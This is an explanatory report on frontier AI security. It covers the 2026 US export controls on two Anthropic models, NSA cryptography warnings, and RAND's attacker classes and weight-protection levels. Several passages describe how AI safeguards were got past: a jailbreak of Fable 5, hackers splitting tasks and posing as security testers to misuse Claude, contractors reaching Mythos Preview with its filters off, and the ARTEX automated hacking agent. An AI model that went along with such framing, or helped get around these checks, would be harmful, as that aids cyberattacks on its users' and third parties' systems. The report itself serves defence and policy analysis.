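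In June 2026 the US government applied export control to two Anthropic models that customers were already using, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were built on the same underlying model. Fable was open to the general public, and Mythos was a version for selected customers with some of Fable's safeguards lifted, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

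On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of security review before release. Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, his administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would have to switch both models off for everyone to comply. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a legal analysis, explains that Anthropic had no technical means of excluding only foreign nationals at such short notice. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

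Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the security concern. It believed the government was worried that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, relays reports that Amazon had described a jailbreak to the administration, and that this worried the White House about China's access to the model. Someone who got past the safeguards could have used the model's full cyber skills, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

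Officials had recent evidence of those skills. The day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. In a milder account, an unnamed official later told the news agency AP that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

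Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and did not justify the government's response. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, also asked the administration to lift the directive. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so withdrawing them would deprive defenders of a useful tool while adversaries kept improving their own. This objection is serious if other available models could do most of what the jailbreak let strangers do, and weaker if they could not. The government published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

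The ban on foreign staff is hard to justify as a response to a jailbreak. A company may need its foreign engineers to repair the safeguards, and engineers who lose access to the model still know what they had learned about how it works. There can be reasons to limit who handles the most sensitive files, since a foreign employee can be a spy or come under pressure from a government at home. But the directive treated British and Chinese engineers alike and did not distinguish between using the model and handling its weights.

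The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the public model, which had been restricted for 18 days when Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

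Commerce relied partly on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq notes that Commerce had not previously treated a whole AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item, or treated access to a model as an export. When a customer in France asks Fable a question, the weights stay with Anthropic and only the answer crosses the border. If such access is an export, Commerce can control any AI service with foreign customers.

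A court might have rejected this reading, but Anthropic complied and the controls ended before any court ruled. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the judicial review that agency decisions normally face, so a company has few grounds to challenge one apart from constitutional ones.

The directive also shows how much power a government has over a model while its weights are secret. Every customer lost access to Fable 5 because of one letter. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could have stopped Anthropic's own service and perhaps those of other American hosts, but not the copies on other people's machines. Even when a model is offered only as a service, it is hard to exclude users by nationality, as the alleged distillation campaigns through fraudulent accounts indicate.

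### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. It described these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency told the operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

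The NSA also signed a calmer statement that day with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes it as saying that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not name the affected systems, but they expected such AI capabilities to spread widely, including to criminals and hostile states. The two statements are compatible, because a weakness that doesn't let anyone read today's messages now can still threaten secrets that must last for decades. Spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

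Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has confirmed part of this. He told the Financial Times that there had been a "new" and "valid" discovery, though he saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes well beyond what any of these officials said.

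Two days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had released papers on a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as people use it today. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different finding, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The finding that worried the agencies had apparently not been published.

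The government's response to the unpublished research is known only from anonymous sources. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to be done by a small team in close coordination with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The Financial Times reported the same request, but neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. Faisal also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers in mid-November, on his own initiative, to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography.

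The reports describe a request, not a legal order, and the NSA probably could not have compelled the companies to stop. Export controls can restrict whom a company tells about an unpublished method, but they do not forbid research. The NSA has relied on cooperation before. In 1981 a panel of academics that had worked with the agency recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send it their papers before publication. A request may be harder to refuse in 2026, because only a few companies have the most capable models and they all depend on the government's goodwill. Anthropic, for example, had learned in June how quickly the Commerce Department could shut down a product.

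A voluntary pause may allow more time to replace vulnerable encryption, which takes years in large organisations. But it binds only the companies that agree to it, and other developers' models may soon be able to find the same weakness. The NSA's warning may have encouraged them to look by confirming that the weakness exists. Withholding the names of the affected systems limits how much the warning helps them, but it also leaves operators unsure what to replace first. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, avoided this problem by urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

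### Which powers work before release, and which after

Before release, a government can require a licence for private transfers of weights or methods, or ask a company to hold back a result. It can also keep a company from selling its algorithm abroad, as China did, or order it to stop serving a model. These powers work because a single organisation holds the material and is within the government's jurisdiction. American law is weakest when the owner wants to publish. Current export controls exclude published information, and a new rule requiring permission to publish research would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Laws that require AI companies to secure their models address theft but do not stop an owner from releasing the weights.

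A government cannot recall a model's weights after release, but it can still forbid hosts in its jurisdiction to offer a dangerous model and prosecute people who use it to commit crimes. The United States also cannot decide whether a Chinese company publishes a model. It could have barred American firms from hosting GLM-5.3, but Z.ai needed no American licence to release it.

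## How a state could steal a model, and the case for military-grade security

A government can order a company to stop serving a model or to keep its weights in the country, but that doesn't stop another government from stealing the weights. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the United States should guard its most dangerous models as carefully as it guards nuclear facilities and cyberweapons.

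The case for military-grade security rests on four claims. A frontier model's weights are worth more to a rival state than the attack would cost. The owner cannot undo the theft. The leading states can carry it out. Strong defences take years to build while models improve within months, so a company that waits until it has a dangerous model will be too late to protect it. Arnold's opponents reply that companies already have good reason to protect their property, and that export controls will slow China down in the meantime.

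### Five classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each class has a rough ceiling of people, time and money:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
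| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

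OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has access, and RAND judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment.

A state can do more than the budgets suggest. An intelligence service also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications and, at OC5, access built up over decades. If it owns a working attack on a widely used program, it can use that attack in many operations, so one more theft costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND cites reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the Pentagon budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. North Korea, a much poorer country, allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on them.

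AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how an OC5 operation might proceed. While hackers probe the company's network, recruiters approach its employees and logistics specialists tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre. Other teams study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside. The company may catch one of these teams without noticing the rest.

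### What a stolen model is worth

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that training runs for frontier models were approaching $1 billion by August 2025. If a model is worth $1 billion to a state, an OC4 operation that costs $10 million breaks even with a 1 percent chance of success. An OC5 operation can cost as much as the training run, so it makes sense only for a state that wants something it cannot buy, such as a year's head start or a model that needs more chips than export controls let the state have.

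The value of stolen weights does not last. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by perhaps four to eight months, so a state that steals a model already on sale gains only about that much time, and it still needs chips to run its copy. *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a state that wants to reach the frontier has to steal models before their release. The most attractive target would be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because the thief could use it to help build a successor. The claim that weights are worth stealing is therefore strong for a few unreleased or restricted models, but much weaker for a model that a free download can nearly match.

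Theft is irreversible because a company cannot recall stolen weights, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. A secret copy does less damage as the model becomes outdated. But a state could use the copy in the months before then to find flaws in its rivals' computer systems, and it could keep the access it gained even after the model was obsolete.

### Nine kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, grouped into nine categories. Four of the categories are familiar from ordinary computer crime. Attackers exploit software flaws to run their own code on the company's machines. They steal or guess employees' passwords. They find a weakness in the system that decides who may log in, or bypass it altogether, perhaps because somebody left a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

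Other attacks take more preparation. An attacker can go through a supplier, as thieves did when they reached Mercor through LiteLLM. Spies can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of their own people hired. They can enter the building, and RAND's most extreme examples are armed break-ins and military takeovers. They can also tap communications or pick up signals that computers give off. This may work even if a machine has no internet connection. The last category, which is specific to AI, covers distillation and flaws in machine-learning software.

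Any of these routes may lead to the weights, so strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its model to a bribed engineer.

RAND's experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. For example, RAND (2024) said in announcing the study that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 percent chance.

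These percentages are expert judgements of the chance of completing one step of an attack, not of stealing a model, and they assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic protection. A theft usually takes several steps, which widens the difference between attackers. If a theft takes four independent steps, an attacker with an 80 percent chance at each completes all of them 41 percent of the time, while one with a 20 percent chance at each does so about once in 600 tries.

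The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought the protection RAND recommends against criminal syndicates would be enough against anyone. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Both groups included people with professional experience, so the scores for leading states deserve much less confidence than those for amateurs.

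### Why repeated attempts matter

A company that stops 19 attacks out of 20 may still lose its model, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5 percent chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The same formula gives the other values here:

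| Chance per attempt | Over 20 attempts | Over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the total risk from 20 attempts below 10 percent, the company would have to limit each attempt's chance of success to about 0.5 percent.

A leading state has the means to make a hundred attempts. The top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, according to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopt from the 2024 study. At the full $10 million each, 100 operations would cost $1 billion, less than a third of what the Pentagon budgeted for cyber operations in 2020. Those operations have to cover all of a state's targets, including foreign ministries and armies. Twenty attempts on AI companies would take at most a fifth of the year's operations, which seems plausible for a government that considers AI central to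 its power.

The formula exaggerates the risk because it treats the attempts as independent, which in practice they are not. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has a hidden weakness. If it has one, each attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. The average chance of success per attempt is still 5 percent, but the chance of losing the model over 20 attempts falls from 64 to 44 percent. A company that detects an attack can also close the route before the next one. On the other hand, several companies have models near the frontier, and a state can concentrate on whichever is easiest to steal from.

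### What has been stolen so far

None of the best-known incidents is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a foreign state. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites LLaMA and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. It also reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. That kind of access might let strangers use a model, but it would not give them its weights.

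In the clearest case of espionage, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that, according to the indictment, he began in 2021, shortly after a Chinese AI startup offered him a job as chief technology officer. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a San Francisco jury has since convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Cipher Brief calls this the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Ding took designs and know-how, not a model. But Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that stolen AI code is quicker to put to use than stolen chip secrets, because someone who steals chip secrets still has to build the hardware.

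Contractors caused the most serious of these incidents in 2026. A few people at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took weights or customer data. The case is still worrying because the contractors did not need an intelligence service's skills and Anthropic did not detect them itself.

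RAND argues that known attacks are only a subset of those that take place. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public. This is RAND's reply to the reasonable objection that more thefts of weights should have come to light if states are as capable as it believes.

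The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence that none has happened if thefts usually become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If only one in five such thefts would become public, hearing of none should lower her estimate to 44 percent. If four in five would, it should fall to 17 percent. RAND's reply makes the lower rate more plausible, so the lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, though it is still not evidence that one has.

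If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers collected well over a hundred million answers from Claude for distillation in the summer of 2026, those developers probably did not have its weights, since with the weights they could have produced the answers on their own machines. But China's intelligence services could have had the weights without sharing them with commercial companies. A state might also not have bothered with a difficult theft if its companies could get much of what they wanted through distillation.

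### AI as a tool of attackers

RAND wrote its definitions in 2024, when an operation needed people for nearly every step. In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and by Anthropic's estimate the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. As many as four intrusions succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers working for the targets. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". No independent agency had confirmed this when the report came out, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

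The attack did not depend on an unusually powerful model. Jason Van der Schyff, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) that the hackers apparently split their work into small, harmless-looking requests, so the model did not detect their purpose.

Models have improved since then. In an earlier RAND study, people with August 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder hacking challenges, and even those with some security background struggled. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a program that lets a model act on a computer by itself, on the same challenges. It solved each one in under an hour, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and running the whole set cost less than $20.

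Tests by Britain's AISI support the same conclusion. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated networks with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so the $10,000 that RAND allows a lone professional would pay for more than 200 attempts. But both sets of tests used systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues take AISI's report on Mythos Preview as a sign that such systems may soon be too easy to attack for tests on them to be informative, and they want future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Defenders can also use AI, which may offset some of the attackers' gain.

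In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free program for testing security in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that by November, Microsoft had seen groups it links to China and North Korea using the program. An FBI alert of 13 November warned that people with little technical skill could use it to attack many targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the developer had withdrawn the program in October, but copies remained in circulation.

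Automated attacks can compromise many targets even when most attempts fail. In October, a group aligned with China used the AI hacking tool ARTEX to try to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise. The security firm Huntress found at least 162 compromised, or about 7 percent, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

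American officials also suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to break into systems connected to the FBI and other US agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, which relays a New York Times report from December, says investigators had not established whether the intruders obtained anything particularly sensitive. China denies involvement. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* says the breaches may have been ordinary opportunistic probing, although experts found it unusual for so many to succeed at once.

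ARTEX would be a poor tool for quietly stealing a model. In one campaign it produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, as many as 2,900 a minute, which a company with any monitoring should notice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that their makers may design later ones to be harder to detect. A state could also use an easily detected tool to find a forgotten supplier portal, then have people carry out the rest of the theft.

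If AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an OC4 operation, a state could run five to ten times as many with the same staff. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, going from 20 attempts to 200 would raise the chance of at least one success from 18 to 87 percent. The real increase is likely to be smaller, because entering a building or recruiting an employee still takes people. The change may be greater at the lower end of RAND's scale, where an attacker with little money can now do things that used to need a team of professionals.

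### How long defences take

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the measures needed to do so might take about five years to develop and install. It also listed urgent improvements, such as letting fewer people handle the weights, and a company could make most of them within about a year. Protection against criminals should therefore take less time than protection against leading states.

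Companies can hire people faster than they can replace buildings, hardware and suppliers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from the period when RAND was preparing its study, reports that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people to a few dozen in about two years. But a large team cannot quickly check every component in a data centre that is already running. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta relays a Financial Times report that, as of December 2026, neither company had yet reached the security level RAND recommends for defending against leading states.

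Companies have an incentive to protect a model that cost them a fortune, as Arnold's opponents say, but they weigh their own losses, and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that strict security slows a company down relative to less careful competitors, and that each company would rather let others pay to fix the free software they all use. Even companies that take theft seriously will therefore probably spend less on security than the public would want.

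Arnold therefore wants the government to set stricter requirements for more dangerous models. It would leave low-risk models alone. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to report on safety and keep especially sensitive material secret, including weights and new methods. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The government would pay part of the cost.

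Some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He relies on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights, but he cites no confirmed theft of weights. He also mentions attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, but these are evidence of a sabotage risk rather than a way to steal the model. Classifying methods that private companies develop would probably also require a new law.

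A company that could employ only people with security clearances might also lose much of the talent that gives it its lead. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and a government background check can take months or years.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes something narrower. He told AI Frontiers that the strictest protection would apply only to small groups working directly with the weights, since most work at an AI company does not require reading them. He also thinks a project needs that protection only if it is critical to keep out a top-priority state operation. His proposal avoids much of the cost of Arnold's plan and fits the evidence better, because only a few models are likely to be worth a billion-dollar theft. But if the facilities take five years to build, a company has to start before it has trained the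 model that will need them, without knowing whether that model will be one of those few. Competitors may also have published something equally capable by the time the facilities are ready.

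## Protecting model weights: the five security levels

RAND's 2024 study describes five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. Each level is a list of measures meant to stop the attacker class of the same number, and it includes all the measures in the levels below it. RAND developed the levels with the experts it interviewed. It calls them benchmarks rather than a standard, so a company may reach the same protection by other means.

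| Level | Meant to stop | Main additions | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs | Very little |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside reviews, security staff on call day and night | Hardware login keys, no personal use of work devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted ways of using the weights, an insider programme | Researchers cannot copy the weights freely or run many common tools on them |
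| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | No phones near the weights, a day's wait for some code changes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | Complete network isolation or special hardware, armed guards | Nobody works with the system alone, and most work on the weights happens on site |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of measures that any careful technology company takes, and RAND's experts largely agreed on them. Defense against the company's own employees begins at SL3, and from that level on, researchers can no longer use the weights as they like. By SL4 the security team has about 100 people and can veto products and working practices that would weaken protection.

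### Fewer copies, fewer people

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the worst-protected copy matters most. At SL2, researchers may make copies if they keep them on secured servers. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central places. Making another full copy, for example for a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

RAND also limits how many people can work with these copies. Its SL3 list allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Each extra person gives a spy another chance to find someone who will cooperate. If one employee in 1,000 would hand over the weights, a group of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such person. The chance is 9.5 percent for a group of 100 and 2 percent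 for a group of 20.

Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes letting researchers do more without reading the weights. For instance, someone fine-tuning a model could send in examples, receive the output of the model's final layer, and send back corrections. This does not suit every kind of research, because popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access.

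### Requiring a second person

At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights. SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours, so an intruder who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. At SL5, even authorised staff may work with the system only when another trusted person is present.

A company can enforce the rule mathematically by splitting the key that decrypts the weights. If the key is a number K, the company gives one officer a random number A and the other K − A, with the subtraction wrapping round like the hours on a clock. Neither officer can learn anything about K from their own number, but adding the two numbers gives K.

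In the group of 20 above, the chance that at least two people would hand over the weights is about 0.02 percent, roughly a hundredth of the chance that at least one would. The real benefit of requiring two people is smaller, because a spy who has recruited one person may also recruit that person's friend, or the recruit may trick an honest colleague into approving.

### Limiting what can leave

Because the weights are a large file, a cap on outgoing data can protect them even after an intruder has broken in unnoticed. If a model takes up S bytes and only r bytes a day can leave, removing all of it takes at least S/r days, so a 1-terabyte file behind a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would take at least 100 days. At SL4 the company builds the cap into the equipment, for example by using cables with limited bandwidth, so that an intruder cannot switch it off in software.

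A thief may not need the whole file. A copy with only four bits per weight still works fairly well, and part of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough for some dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to plan as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. On that assumption the 1-terabyte model counts as 100 gigabytes, and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day gives the defenders only ten days. Most of the caps RAND suggests are much stricter:

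| Cap | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the file's size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 percent of the file's size a year (SL3, for researchers running their own code) | 100 years | 10 years |

The SL5 figure covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper, and several people have to review each transfer.

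Caps on outgoing data suit research storage because researchers mostly need to take out small results, such as test scores, graphs and a few pages of text. A service with many customers has to send far more. A billion 2-kilobyte answers a day, for example, add up to 2 terabytes, twice the size of the model, so any cap on the whole service low enough to prevent theft would also cut off customers. Separate caps on each server help somewhat. If 1,000 servers share the work equally, each needs to send only 2 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controls one of them would need 500 days to remove the full file. But the company then has to keep the thief from reaching the other servers and rely more on monitoring for unusual traffic.

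RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both views could be right about different systems, since a cap that hardly affects a small research group might make a busy commercial service unusable.

The most detailed plan for using caps comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for the top level. They say the model has to be much larger than the output people need from it, and that otherwise the company needs other controls. To reduce that output, a company can strip out the model's reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. It can also have the protected model send only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

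Training one model across several data centres is harder to fit under a cap, because the sites normally exchange large updates constantly. Under the draft, staff would have to carry anything above the limit between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one such exchange a day, but they leave open whether this is practical.

### Keeping weights encrypted while a chip uses them

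A company can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system may be able to read the decrypted weights. Confidential computing protects the weights with a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that never leaves it. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature and records what it has loaded. It then signs this record with its key, a step called attestation. The owner of the weights sends them only after verifying this second signature, which shows that the chip is genuine and running approved software. The weights are encrypted so that only this chip can decrypt them. The chip runs the model inside the protected area and releases only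 the answer.

With this arrangement the owner no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or the server's operating system, but still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software. If that software can output the weights, encryption does not protect them. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only code that the owner has audited and signed. It also wants the area to resist physical tampering.

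In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although the technology for AI chips was not yet ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend partly on the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks, so a company that uses these chips still needs guards. A research design called Ascend-CC does not require the owner to trust the main processor, which suggests that the first gap can be closed.

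For SL5, RAND proposes a more restrictive device, modelled on the hardware security modules in which organisations keep their most valuable encryption keys. It would hold the weights inside a tamper-proof case, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function for reading the weights out. A company could then serve customers without putting the weights on an ordinary server, though the device would not prevent distillation. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still discusses such hardware as potentially useful where ordinary confidential computing is not secure enough.

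### Disconnecting the network

The oldest of these ideas is the air gap, which means giving a computer no link to the outside world. Nobody can then break into it over the internet, and data leaves only when someone carries it out. SL4 still allows a few connections, through simple hardware that can only pass requests to the model and return its answers. At SL5, RAND wants every copy of the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside one of the special devices it proposes.

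The design by Thiergart and colleagues has an air-gapped network with smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside it. The network can connect several sites, including offices in cities, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Each enclave is in a single building and contains the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs there, which rules out the usual practice of typing commands and seeing the results immediately. They can experiment more freely in the rest of the network.

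The buildings follow the rules for rooms in which American officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. These rooms generally have no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Metal shielding on the racks that process the weights weakens escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

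An air gap also cuts customers off from the model. The draft is written mainly for a company whose models have begun to automate AI research, when the company may earn more by using a model internally than by offering it to the public. Before then, a company that isolated a model would lose much of its income from it. In a talk given a year before the draft (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*), the draft's lead author listed as an open problem whether companies could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

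### Checking staff and suppliers

An isolated network still depends on the people who enter the building. At SL3 the company checks every employee's background, rescreens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed warning signs before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. SL4 adds a stricter programme like the one the American military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and help from counterintelligence specialists, because spies may threaten them as well as bribe them.

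Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. Candidates fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company also interviews candidates for the higher tiers and their references. But a company has no access to intelligence files, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. The draft therefore leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

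Government methods alone would not solve this. Thiergart argues that official clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would make research far too slow. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to remote data centres. To accommodate them, the draft allows offices in cities, but those offices must meet the same building rules.

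Equipment needs similar scrutiny, because a chip altered in the factory could defeat every other protection. At SL3 a company buys from suppliers with a good security record. SL4 requires an audit of the source code in all hardware, and RAND singled out network cards and AI chips as especially large gaps. At SL5 the company makes its own hardware or buys from a short list of highly trusted suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies X-ray critical parts and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. This would catch some kinds of tampering, but few companies could inspect every chip in a large data centre.

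### Several layers, and people who try to break them

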